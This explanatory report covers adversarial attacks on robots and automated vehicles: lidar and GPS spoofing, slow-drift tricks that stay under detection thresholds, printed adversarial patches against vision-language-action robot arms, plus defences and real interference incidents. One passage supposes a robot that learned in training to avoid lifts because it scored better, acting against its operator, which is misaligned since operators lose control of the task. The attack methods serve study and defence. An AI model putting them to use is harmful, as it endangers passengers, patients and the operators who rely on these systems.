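# Adversarial attacks on AI-driven robots and automated systems, and the risks of society's over-reliance on digital technology

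## How an AI-driven robot works and where it can be attacked

An AI-driven robot is a machine that uses trained models, usually neural networks, to interpret sensor data and choose how to move. Examples include driverless taxis, drones, warehouse arms and hospital delivery carts. These robots can break down by accident, like any machine, but people can also make them fail on purpose by deceiving the sensors, misleading the models, giving hostile instructions or taking over the software. A hospital or transport network that depends heavily on these robots loses more when someone stops them.

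### The loop

A hospital delivery robot is a good example because its job is simple. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) describes a medical assistant at an Indiana cancer centre who used to make 10 to 15 trips a day carrying specimens, the kind of errand that hospitals now give to robots. In Moscow, six robots in two hospitals made more than 4,500 deliveries in three months, including 2,851 laboratory runs, according to *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026) from the city news agency, mskagency.ru.

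Suppose a nurse puts a blood sample in the robot's drawer and picks the laboratory as the destination. Software uses raw readings from the camera, the wheel counters and the lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) to estimate the robot's position and build a grid of free and occupied floor. A planner uses the grid and a stored map to set waypoints along the corridor, and a controller converts the next waypoint into motor commands. The robot rolls forward a few centimetres, which changes the sensor readings slightly, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

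*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) calls these steps sense, plan and act. Some newer robots merge them in a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction in words directly into movements. These robots still follow the same loop, but there are fewer points where it can be inspected.

### What an attacker can reach

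| Part | Route in | Effect on the delivery robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | False signals (spoofing) or noise that drowns out true ones (jamming) | It misjudges where it is or what stands in front of it |
| Trained model | A printed pattern in the camera's view (an adversarial patch) | It misreads a scene that its camera recorded correctly |
| Instructions | A request worded to get past the model's training (a jailbreak), or hostile text on a sign (prompt injection) | It carries out a task that its operator forbids |
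| Training data | Doctored examples that plant a hidden behaviour (a backdoor) | It works normally until the chosen trigger appears |
| Onboard software | A flaw in the operating system or drivers | The attacker commands the motors directly |
| Wireless link | Delayed, dropped or forged messages | Commands arrive late, or wrong, or never |
| Cloud service | A corrupted map, update or shared model | Every robot in the fleet inherits the problem |

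An attacker has to act at different times to target different parts of the robot. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) follow a robot from the collection of its training data to the memories and updates it gathers in use. They point out that a robot that stores its experience can store the result of an attack as if it were legitimate and keep learning from it.

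More capable robots have more parts that can be attacked. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, is organised around this idea: a door lock with face recognition offers an attacker little beyond its camera, while a robot that also talks, plans, handles objects and remembers offers much more. This seems right as a count of the ways to attack a robot, but it is a less reliable measure of risk, because a second sensor can also be used to check the first.

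### Threat models and success rates

An adversarial attack is a deliberate act that makes an automated system behave in a way its operator does not want. Nobody can judge whether a robot is secure against attack without first specifying the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. This specification is called a threat model.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on predictive models in a similar way. The attacker may want to deny service (the sample never arrives), corrupt the output (it arrives at the wrong ward) or extract private information. A bored visitor and a disgruntled engineer at the robot's supplier might both want to delay the sample. The visitor can reach only the corridor, but the engineer may have access to the training data, so a defence against the visitor may not stop the engineer.

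An attack depends as much on what the attacker knows about the model as on which parts of the robot they can reach. To fool a model f on an image x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, that makes the error L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals and can use calculus to find which way to shift each pixel. An attacker with black-box access can only query the model and see its outputs, so they must estimate that direction from many queries, or work it out on a similar model and hope the attack also works on the target.

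Researchers mostly study white-box attacks. In Li and colleagues' table of attacks on camera perception, 20 of the 29 are white-box. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, finds that black-box versions are usually weaker and that some white-box assumptions are hard to believe. For instance, one satellite-navigation attack needs the victim's own lidar image, which a distant attacker is unlikely to have. White-box results are still useful for judging how bad an attack could be if the model leaked, but a hospital can't use them to judge what a stranger in the corridor could do without access to the model.

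Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of trials in which they have their intended effect. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested two driving models that produce written reasoning along with a path. The most effective attacks, which targeted the path, succeeded in 72% of trials on the older model, Alpamayo1, and 48% on its successor, Alpamayo1.5. Some of the test drives were unsafe even without an attack, so success rates should be reported alongside the ordinary failure rate. If a delivery robot misses its door in 10 of 100 undisturbed runs and in 48 of 100 under attack, the attack accounts for about 38 of the misses.

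What counts as a successful attack also matters. Fooling an object detector in one image is a much smaller effect than making a vehicle hit something, and Zhang and colleagues stress that fooling the detector does not guarantee a collision.

### Attacks, faults and misuse

When the robot stops outside the lift and the blood sample spoils, the stoppage is an attack only if someone set out to cause it against the operator's wishes. A burned-out motor is a random fault. If the lidar registers reflections in a polished floor as walls, and nobody tested for polished floors, that is a design error, and it will recur in every hospital with such a floor. If the hospital's own manager parked the robot there to block a picket line, that is misuse, because the robot obeyed its rightful operator. The model might also have learned in training to avoid lifts because trips without them scored better. In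 that case, the robot acts against its operator without anyone prompting it.

Two kinds of attack are hard to fit into this scheme. A backdoor counts as an attack because somebody planted the behaviour earlier, even though the robot appears to misbehave unprompted. Owners who jailbreak their own robots get what they want, but NIST still treats attempts to get around a developer's protections as attacks. This makes sense only if the developer's limits count alongside the operator's wishes.

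In 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the hoods of empty driverless cars. The car flashes its lights and stays put until someone removes the cone, according to LAist's *Armed With Traffic Cones, Protesters Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars*. The group complained that the cars "block buses, emergency vehicles, and everyday traffic" (Fortune, 2023). In Denver, a man has trapped Waymo's robotaxis behind cones and thrown eggs at them more than 30 times, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) reports that the district attorney's office saw no crime because it saw no damage, though Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000.

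The prankster who stops a driverless taxi with a cone knows nothing about its software, and the car is arguably doing what its designers intended. This is still an attack, because the prankster deliberately caused behaviour that the operator did not want. NIST covers a narrower subject, attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learned models, which probably excludes the cone. That definition is useful to researchers who study models, but the passenger is delayed whichever definition is used.

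*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) looked for needless caution in planners, the software that chooses between driving on, stopping and changing lane. It excluded objects placed directly in the car's path, since stopping for those is correct. An attacker can therefore stop a car with a cone in its way without exploiting a bug. The study found nine cases of needless caution in three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. In simulation, cardboard boxes lying entirely off the road could bring a car to a permanent stop on an empty street. The bug was that the planner added a safety margin around each box, and the margins took up the lane. The researchers needed white-box access to find these cases, but anyone could place the boxes.

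Cones can also fail to stop self-driving cars. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that a June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. A passenger describes such a ride in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026): "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away." Nobody tricked those cars, so this is a design error. Designers face a trade-off, because a car that yields to every cone is easy to strand, but making it yield less readily will presumably lead it into more roadworks.

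Neupane and colleagues describe how researchers in 2020 subtly altered a speed-limit sign and made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour. If sun and rain had worn the sign into the same shape, the camera would have recorded the same pixels and the model would have made the same mistake, so the car has no way to distinguish an attack from ordinary wear. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about lidar in *From bits to atoms*, where a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure.

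Attacks differ from accidental failures in timing and place. Weather wears down signs regardless of traffic, and enough test miles will show roughly how often that causes trouble. An attacker can choose the location and repeat the attack. Wan and colleagues give the example of blocking the road in front of a fire station. The failure rate under attack can therefore be higher than the rate measured in ordinary driving, even if the same repair, such as a better sign reader, would help with both. Under this definition, deliberately sending the car past a sign known to be faded is an attack, even though nobody touched the sign.

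### Why a robot differs from a chatbot

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons to think machines that act physically are harder to secure than language models.

The first is that a decision can be correct as worded but dangerous when the robot carries it out. A robot told to grasp a fragile glass quickly may pick the correct glass but accelerate too hard for friction to hold it, so the glass slips or breaks.

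The same action can have different consequences in different physical states. Pushing an object to the edge of a table is fine during cleaning but hazardous when a person is close by. Ma and colleagues contrast this with digital systems, where they say identical inputs give identical outputs. This overstates the difference, since chatbots commonly choose their words partly at random. Still, a fixed list of approved actions can't keep a robot safe when its surroundings change.

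Errors also spread from one part of the robot to the next. If something partly hides the object a robot should pick up, the software may select a slightly wrong target. The planner then makes a sound plan for that wrong target, and the controller carries it out accurately.

Finally, a series of individually safe steps can produce an unsafe result. In assembly work, a robot may tighten each fastener correctly but in an order that leaves the finished joint weak.

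The last two reasons also apply to software agents. An agent that edits files for hours can compound its errors, and can do damage through a series of harmless-looking steps. The first two reasons depend on having a body, as does the risk of physical damage that no backup can restore, such as a broken glass. All four apply to accidents as well as attacks. They help attackers avoid detection because an instruction can cause harm without sounding harmful, and a filter that checks only the words will miss it.

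### How a small error grows

*AD²* (2026) notes that in automated driving, the output of one step shapes the input of the next. The same is true of other robots, so a small mistake can grow, unlike a mistake in interpreting a single photograph. If the delivery robot's camera places a doorway slightly too far to the left, the robot steers left, sees the doorway from a worse angle, and misjudges its position by more.

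The effect of any attack depends on whether the rest of the system shrinks or enlarges the error it introduces. In a simple model, each pass around the loop multiplies the old error e by g and the attack adds a fresh error d, so the new error is g·e + d. Starting from zero error, with d at 1 cm and g at 0.5, the error never exceeds 2 cm, however long the attack lasts. With the same d but g at 1.2, it reaches about 26 cm after ten passes and almost 190 cm after twenty. Real robots are less tidy than this model, but the same distinction applies to them.

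There is evidence that small input changes can cause large errors even before the robot moves. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) measured how much such changes alter a vehicle's predicted path. For one model at one crossing, the average error along the path grew about twentyfold and the error at its end about 34-fold. Many of the worst paths stayed smooth, so a check for jerky movement could miss them.

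Zhang and colleagues used recorded driving data to trace an error through separate modules. They made the software label a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second. The tracking module dropped the car's history and began a new track for the supposed motorcycle. That track was too short for the prediction module to use, so it stopped forecasting where the car was heading. They add that the result depends on the particular tracker and predictor.

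A robot can also fail when its perception works correctly. In tests reported in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a delay of 250 milliseconds or the loss of 5% of messages between vehicle and cloud was enough to make the vehicle leave its lane. With the same delay, a delivery robot moving at a walking pace of 1.2 metres per second would steer based on where it was 30 cm earlier.

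Vehicles have ways to limit the effect of sensor errors, which makes these attacks harder. Filters smooth out momentary errors, so an attacker usually has to keep up the deception over many camera frames, which is much harder than fooling one. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate, so an object erased from the lidar data may still show up on camera. Attackers can sometimes defeat fusion by attacking two sensors at once or by making the corrupted one dominate the estimate. But Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tried only four of them against fused sensors. Most published successes therefore come from systems that are less protected against sensor errors than a real vehicle is likely to be.

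## False signals sent to sensors

Lidar and satellite navigation work out distances from the time a signal takes to travel. Anyone who can send the right kind of light or radio wave can interfere with that timing without touching the machine or knowing about its trained models. Jamming leaves the sensor with no usable data, while spoofing gives it false signals that it processes as real ones, so the machine carries on with wrong data. The evidence on lidar attacks comes from test tracks and laboratories, but ships and aircraft encounter satellite-navigation interference every day.

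### Lidar

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times its reflection. It calculates the distance to the object as R = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. A wall 45 metres away returns the pulse after 300 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse arrives after only 200 nanoseconds and the lidar mistakes it for the reflection, the lidar calculates a distance of 30 metres, which is 15 metres too short.

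Attackers can use false pulses to make a lidar detect objects that aren't there or miss ones that are. To add a false wall, they have to time their pulses to match the direction the lidar is pointing, which is very hard with newer lidars because they vary their timing at random. Removing a real object takes less precision, because a flood of pulses can mask the true reflections, but the attack has to last longer. A pedestrian must stay hidden until the car can no longer stop, whereas a false wall may make the car brake hard after only a few frames.

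Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested both kinds on moving vehicles. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, the target moved at no more than 5 km/h and the attacker was within 15 metres. In the new test, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The researchers aimed lasers at the car from the roadside, up to 110 metres away, and tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

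At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. The car needs about that distance to brake at that speed, not counting reaction time. Without an attack, the object detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres, so the attack accounts for nearly all the misses just before the car must brake.

The results were less clear for a second lidar, which used pulse fingerprinting to check that returning light carried the pattern it had sent out. A modified attack got past this check and had a 100% success rate at 60 km/h while the car was more than 40 metres away. Between 20 and 30 metres, the success rate was 50%, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range without an attack, so the attack may have made no difference there.

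Sato and colleagues then attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware. At 5 km/h it ran into an inflatable dummy car, though without the attack it had stopped 7 metres short. At 15 km/h a ghost wall brought it to a halt for as long as the attack lasted. The vehicle used only an older lidar to detect obstacles. The fast test therefore had a human driver, and the self-driving vehicle never went above 15 km/h. Sato and colleagues think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible, but they did not demonstrate one, and they accept that commercial robotaxis may have other protections.

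*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how a cheap flat mirror, with no costly equipment, can make a lidar detect objects that aren't there and miss ones that are. The mirror reflects the laser beam towards something off to the side, but the lidar calculates positions as if the beam had travelled in a straight line. The reflected object therefore appears to be behind the mirror, and whatever is really there disappears. In road experiments and simulation, this disrupted Autoware's object detection and led to hazardous driving. Pulse fingerprinting presumably can't prevent the attack, since the returning light is the lidar's own.

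Many robots also use lidar to find their position, by matching each scan against earlier scans or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked this process under conditions fairly favourable to the attacker, with a victim that follows a fixed route, like a driverless bus, and has no other means of finding its position. A follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), used a test rig with a lidar and a motion sensor, built to resemble a small mobile robot. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time against three position-finding programs, judged by how far the computed path departed from the path without an attack. Adding a motion sensor therefore does not necessarily protect a robot, at least with ordinary position-finding software.

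Sound can disturb motion sensors, even though they need no signal from outside. The gyroscopes and accelerometers in drones and small robots contain a tiny moving mass and measure how it shifts. Loud sound near the mass's natural frequency shakes it, so the sensor registers movement that isn't happening. A drone that corrects for a false tilt can lose stability. However, sound weakens quickly with distance, and padding or a different mounting can block much of it.

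### How a satellite receiver finds its position

GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts are global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The signal travels only one way, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes this distance by 30 metres.

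The receiver's own clock is also slightly wrong, by an unknown amount b. For each satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position and sᵢ the satellite's. The position has three coordinates, and b makes a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

If a spoofer delays all the false signals by the same amount, the solution assigns the whole delay to b, so the computed position stays right but the clock is wrong. This can still do harm, because ships set their clocks by GPS and power grids rely on its timing. If the delays differ but are consistent with one another, the computed position x changes instead. The equations still agree, so the calculation itself gives no sign of a fault.

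The ordinary civil GPS signal can be imitated because its format is published and it carries no proof of where it came from. It is also very weak by the time it reaches the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower it. Todd Humphreys of the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory says in its *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* that no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can use any other signal, and he calls the ordinary signal 15 years out of date.

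Spoofing is more dangerous to aircraft than jamming, according to *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the international airline association. Crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving signals, whereas a false position may set off no warning. The false position also feeds into other equipment, and it can cause the terrain alarm to sound a needless "pull up" warning or fail to sound when a mountain is close. The alarm is meant to catch navigation errors, so it is a poor safeguard if it fails when the navigation does.

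A receiver can also keep malfunctioning after the interference ends. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found a significant number in which the receiver took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner cruising at 850 km/h covers over 400 kilometres in that time.

### The record in the air

IATA counted about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate roughly doubled, from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 57.1 in 2025, although it barely rose in 2025. The data come from equipment on the aircraft, so they don't depend on pilots' reports. But they don't separate deliberate interference from solar storms or faulty transmitters, and they probably miss much of the spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing.

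The strongest evidence of deliberate interference comes from the Baltic region. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the UN's aviation agency that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, including more than 27% of the region's flights in April (GPS World, *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*). The governments traced the sources to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov. In January 2026, 14 European states repeated the accusation in an open letter to the shipping industry, *The growing risks to maritime safety* (2026). Moscow denies it (Coast FM, *Jamming of ship navigation systems poses 'real risk to life', experts warn*, 2026). Independent findings from the six governments would be stronger evidence than a joint report, but the interference has persisted near the same border, which makes an accidental cause hard to believe.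 *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast* (Parsonson, 2026) reports that a Polish state institute found major disruption on 63% of days in August 2026.

Single episodes are harder to attribute. After interference hit Dutch aviation on 9 November 2026, RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) pointed to a Russian ship as the likely source, but RNTF campaigns for backups to GPS. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the interference over Stockholm, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off. In the same month, a Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio in Finland, but it changed runway and landed on time.

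Much of the public discussion relies on online maps of GNSS interference. Barodzka (2026), in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*, explains that these maps use data that aircraft broadcast, and that people often misread them. A red patch means that aircraft there had poor navigation accuracy, but the transmitter could be well outside the patch. Areas with few flights may look clean because there were too few aircraft to reveal any jamming.

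In the gravest recent case, an air ambulance crashed near Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026, killing all four people on board. The Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) cites the crash investigators' preliminary report that the US military was jamming GPS in the area and that this may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. Three other aircraft had GPS trouble around the same time.

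Before the medical plane crashed, a controller got the military to stop jamming GPS, then told it at ten past midnight that the aircraft was on a visual approach and jamming could resume, according to AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*. The pilots had by then said they could see the airport. In San Mateo Daily Journal's *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, the retired airline pilot John Cox argues that losing GPS alone should not cause a crash, since crews can navigate with ground-based aids or by sight. Investigators have confirmed the jamming, but they say only that it may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, and they have not established that it caused the crash.

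Humphreys thinks the Army was probably jamming to protect civilian aircraft, and that nobody meant to harm the air ambulance. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* explains that the Army runs spoofing tests in the area and drowns out the false signals at the edge of the range so that they don't mislead anyone. Humphreys also suspects that some Gulf states spoof signals along their own shores to misdirect Iranian-designed drones, even though the false signals also affect their own ships and delivery drivers.

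These cases only partly fit the idea of an adversarial attack, because the transmission is deliberate but the disruption to civilians is a side effect that the sender foresees and tolerates. IATA calls military forces the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, so much of the interference airlines experience may be of this kind. The distinction hardly matters to an airline, because its receivers fail in the same way, but it matters for prevention because a government can ask its own army, though not an enemy's, to stop transmitting.

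### The record at sea

The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) cites reports of malicious interference with more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. The numbers vary considerably from month to month. In September 2025, the EU's naval centre, MSCIO, noted a fall in reports but told captains not to trust the decline. A few weeks later, UKMTO (2025), the British office that collects warnings from merchant ships, was still receiving direct reports of GPS interference, consistently concentrated in the Red Sea.

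The grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025 shows how hard it is to establish that interference caused an accident. The day before, UKMTO had passed on several reports of interference in those waters, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. The tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that false signals had corrupted the ship's position, but the operator has not confirmed this, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

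In June the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers evacuated *Adalynn*'s crew of 24. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* shows that *Front Eagle* had been broadcasting a false position. Windward sells maritime tracking, so it has an interest in the subject, but the false position is credible. It is good evidence of interference but weaker evidence that interference caused the collision, because crews also navigate by radar and by sight, and ships sometimes collide without any interference.

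### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

A ship that appears to jump hundreds of kilometres inland has obviously received a false position. Navigation software can catch such errors automatically because it predicts each measurement by adding the movement implied by speed and heading to the last estimated position. Engineers call the difference between the measurement and the prediction the residual, r. The software computes r²/S, where S is the variance expected in r from ordinary sensor noise and uncertainty in the prediction.

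Suppose the standard deviation is 2 metres, so S is 4. A genuine measurement will usually score around 1 or less. If the measured position suddenly jumps 10 metres, the score is 100/4 = 25, and the software raises an alarm and ignores the measurement.

The alarm limit is a compromise between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms. With a limit of 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations, normally distributed noise sets off a false alarm about once in 370 checks, or every 37 seconds at ten checks a second. A car can't stop that often, so its designers would set a higher limit or wait for several alarms in a row, and both choices make it easier for an attacker to avoid detection.

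The test's main weakness is that it can miss slow drift. A spoofer could first match the true position and then shift the false one by 1 metre per step. If the filter (the software that combines prediction and measurement) follows each shift completely, the next prediction starts from the corrupted position. The residual is then only 1 metre each time, and the score is 1/4 = 0.25. That is lower than ordinary noise typically gives, yet after 60 steps the estimate is 60 metres off.

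Real filters move the estimate by only a fraction K of the residual, so under a steady drift of d metres per step the residual settles at d/K.

| Fraction of the residual adopted (K) | Residual settles at | Score r²/S, with S = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 m | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 m | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 m | 25 |

With K at 0.1 and an alarm level of 9, the alarm comes on the ninth step, when the false signal is 9 metres off and the vehicle's own estimate is less than 3 metres off. A low K gives more weight to the filter's predictions, which makes the estimate much harder to shift with false signals but also slows true corrections. If a wheel slips on ice and makes the prediction wrong, a low K keeps the estimate wrong for longer and might cause the vehicle to reject good satellite data. A low K therefore makes sense only for a vehicle with good motion sensors.

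Another remedy is to average the residuals over time. Ordinary errors mostly cancel out, while a drift in one direction accumulates. If the errors are independent, the average of 60 of them has a standard deviation of about 0.26 metres, so a steady 1-metre residual stands out. An attacker can respond by making the position drift more slowly. At a quarter of a metre per step, the average looks like noise again, but the position moves only 15 metres in 60 steps. The test doesn't stop the attack but makes it take longer, and a passing car may be out of range by then.

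### Independent sensors

A vehicle's predicted position is only as accurate as the data used to calculate it, so the most useful sensors are those that a GPS spoofer's transmitter can't affect. Wheel counters, cameras and motion sensors don't depend on satellites. To fool a car that compares their readings with GPS, an attacker has to fake a position that also matches the wheels' rotation and the buildings in view.

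Airline crews do a version of this by hand. IATA advises them to check their position against ground radio beacons, the aircraft's motion sensors, air traffic control and what they can see. *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), tells helicopter pilots to treat every warning that their navigation may be unreliable as real and to switch to backups or visual flying. This helps only if a warning appears, which spoofing may prevent, so routine checks matter more than responding well to alarms.

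Extra sensors help less if they share a weakness. Sato and colleagues point out that several lidars on one car usually cover separate areas to avoid interfering with each other, so an attacker may need to blind only one. Cameras and radar provide better backup for a lidar because they use different signals, although researchers have found ways to attack them too. Zhang and colleagues judge that shifting a vehicle's estimated position requires less continuous deception than hiding an obstacle from its lidar, which suggests that position-finding deserves at least as much protection as obstacle detection.

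If the lidar registers a wall and the camera shows an open road, the car can detect the conflict but may not be able to tell which sensor is wrong. Braking for every such wall lets an attacker stop the car at will, much as the protesters do with traffic cones. Driving on whenever the camera shows an open road is worse if the wall is real. A third sensor can settle the disagreement, provided the attacker hasn't fooled that one as well. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, which at least makes either mistake less harmful. They also think a lidar should be able to recognise a removal attack, because the flood of pulses leaves an unusually random pattern of points.

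### Signal authentication

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a signal. Europe's Galileo satellites add a code to their navigation messages that only the operator can generate, and receivers verify it with a key that the satellites release shortly afterwards. This prevents a spoofer from inventing a valid message. But a receiver also uses a message's arrival time to calculate its position, so an attacker can still mislead it by recording real signals and rebroadcasting them late with the code intact. Detecting this requires a separate timing check, such as a comparison with a good clock in the receiver or the prediction test.

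Authentication also helps only receivers that can use it. If Humphreys is right about built-in aircraft receivers, Galileo's code doesn't currently protect them. Manufacturers are developing receivers that use several satellite systems and frequencies, which would also make narrow jamming less effective, but IATA doubts their value against interference across the whole GNSS band. Humphreys blames the slow progress partly on the strict US certification process for new equipment. The strictness has a purpose, but it seems odd that it should keep aircraft on the signal that is easiest to fake.

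For lidar, the equivalent is pulse fingerprinting, which manufacturers introduced to stop lidars from interfering with one another. A more complex pattern would be harder to match by chance, but it requires more pulses, and doubling the pulses doubles the laser power reaching people's eyes. Sato and colleagues think this limits how strong fingerprinting can become. Authentication also cannot recover a signal that jamming has drowned out, so a vehicle that loses its lidar or satellite position still needs another way to navigate or a safe place to stop.

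## Printed patterns that make a trained model err

A robot can misjudge a scene that its camera has recorded perfectly, because a trained model has to turn the pixels into a decision. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. The most practical kind to use against robots is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed in the camera's view. In 2026 several teams used such patches to make real robot arms fail most of their tasks. However, they tested research models on a handful of tasks, and they counted unfinished tasks rather than damage or injuries.

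### Why a small change can have a large effect

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the weakness with a very simple model. Suppose the model gives each pixel x a weight w and adds up the results:

s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means "clear floor" and a negative score means "obstacle". An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε raises the score most by increasing pixels with positive weights by ε and decreasing those with negative weights by ε. Reversing these changes lowers the score most. In both cases, every change pushes the score in the same direction, so the total shift is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

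If an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the mean absolute weight is 0.01, and each pixel changes by ε = 0.02, a fiftieth of its range, then changing one pixel shifts the score by about 0.0002. Changing all of them can shift it by 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2, which is enough to turn a score of 1 into −1 and flip the answer.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, random changes of ±0.02 typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundred times less than the attacker's changes. A model can therefore handle grainy images for years and still fail on a computed pattern, so random-noise tests are a poor guide to how it will perform under attack.

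For very small changes to an image, a deep network's output changes almost linearly, even though no single list of weights connects pixels to answers. The gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, takes the place of w, and the same sum estimates how far an attacker can push the output. The estimate gets worse further from the original image, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The gradient also differs between images, so a pattern computed for one photograph may not work on another. The sum is an exact limit only in the linear model, where it shows that a score of 3 is safe from any change this small. Proving such a limit for a deep network is much harder.

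Changing every pixel slightly requires access to the camera's data, which a visitor in a hospital corridor doesn't have. A patch instead changes a few pixels by a lot. In the linear example, a patch over 5% of the image covers 500 pixels. If they start mid-grey, each can change by 0.5 in either direction, so the patch can shift the score by 500 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.5. This is a larger shift than the faint change to the whole picture produced.

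Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how a patch's size affects a robot model in simulation, with white-box access to the model. Patches covering up to 1% of the image had a modest effect. At 2% the robot failed 77% of its tasks, and at 5% it failed 99%. These patches contain no message, unlike a sign with a written command, which works because the model reads it correctly.

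### How a pattern survives printing and movement

A printed pattern reaches the model by way of a printer, changing light and a camera that may be moving, so the attacker can't control exact pixel values. The usual solution is to simulate this variety while computing the pattern. The attacker's software pastes the candidate patch δ into many images x, each time with a random transformation T such as a shift, a tilt or a change of brightness. It then adjusts the patch to raise the model's average error:

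maximise over δ the average of L(f(x with T(δ) pasted in), y)

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this method "expectation over transformation". Details that work only at one exact alignment add little to the average, so the search favours patterns that work from many views. The patch will probably be weaker from any one angle than a patch made for that angle, and it may fail from views the attacker didn't simulate.

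Robot researchers have built on this method. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) computes a single patch over random positions, skews and rotations. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also works out how the patch looks from two cameras at once and hides the parts behind other objects.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early demonstration. The researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a trained classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign from various distances and angles. The classifier was a research network that processed cropped pictures of signs, while a driverless car today can also use a map, other sensors and many successive frames. The experiment is good evidence that a printed pattern can still cause errors as the camera moves, but it is too old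 and narrow to show how current cars read signs.

### Experiments on robot arms

Vision-language-action models are an obvious target because they turn camera images directly into movements. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested a printed patch on a real robot arm running OpenVLA, a publicly available model. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so chance is very unlikely to explain either drop.

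The attacker in this experiment sees only the beginning of a task and must then leave one fixed patch in place. Wang and colleagues computed the patch to draw the model's attention (the internal weighting of different parts of the image) away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the arm towards sharp turns. In simulation, the arm's direction mostly changed by 30 to 60 degrees in the first frame after the patch appeared.

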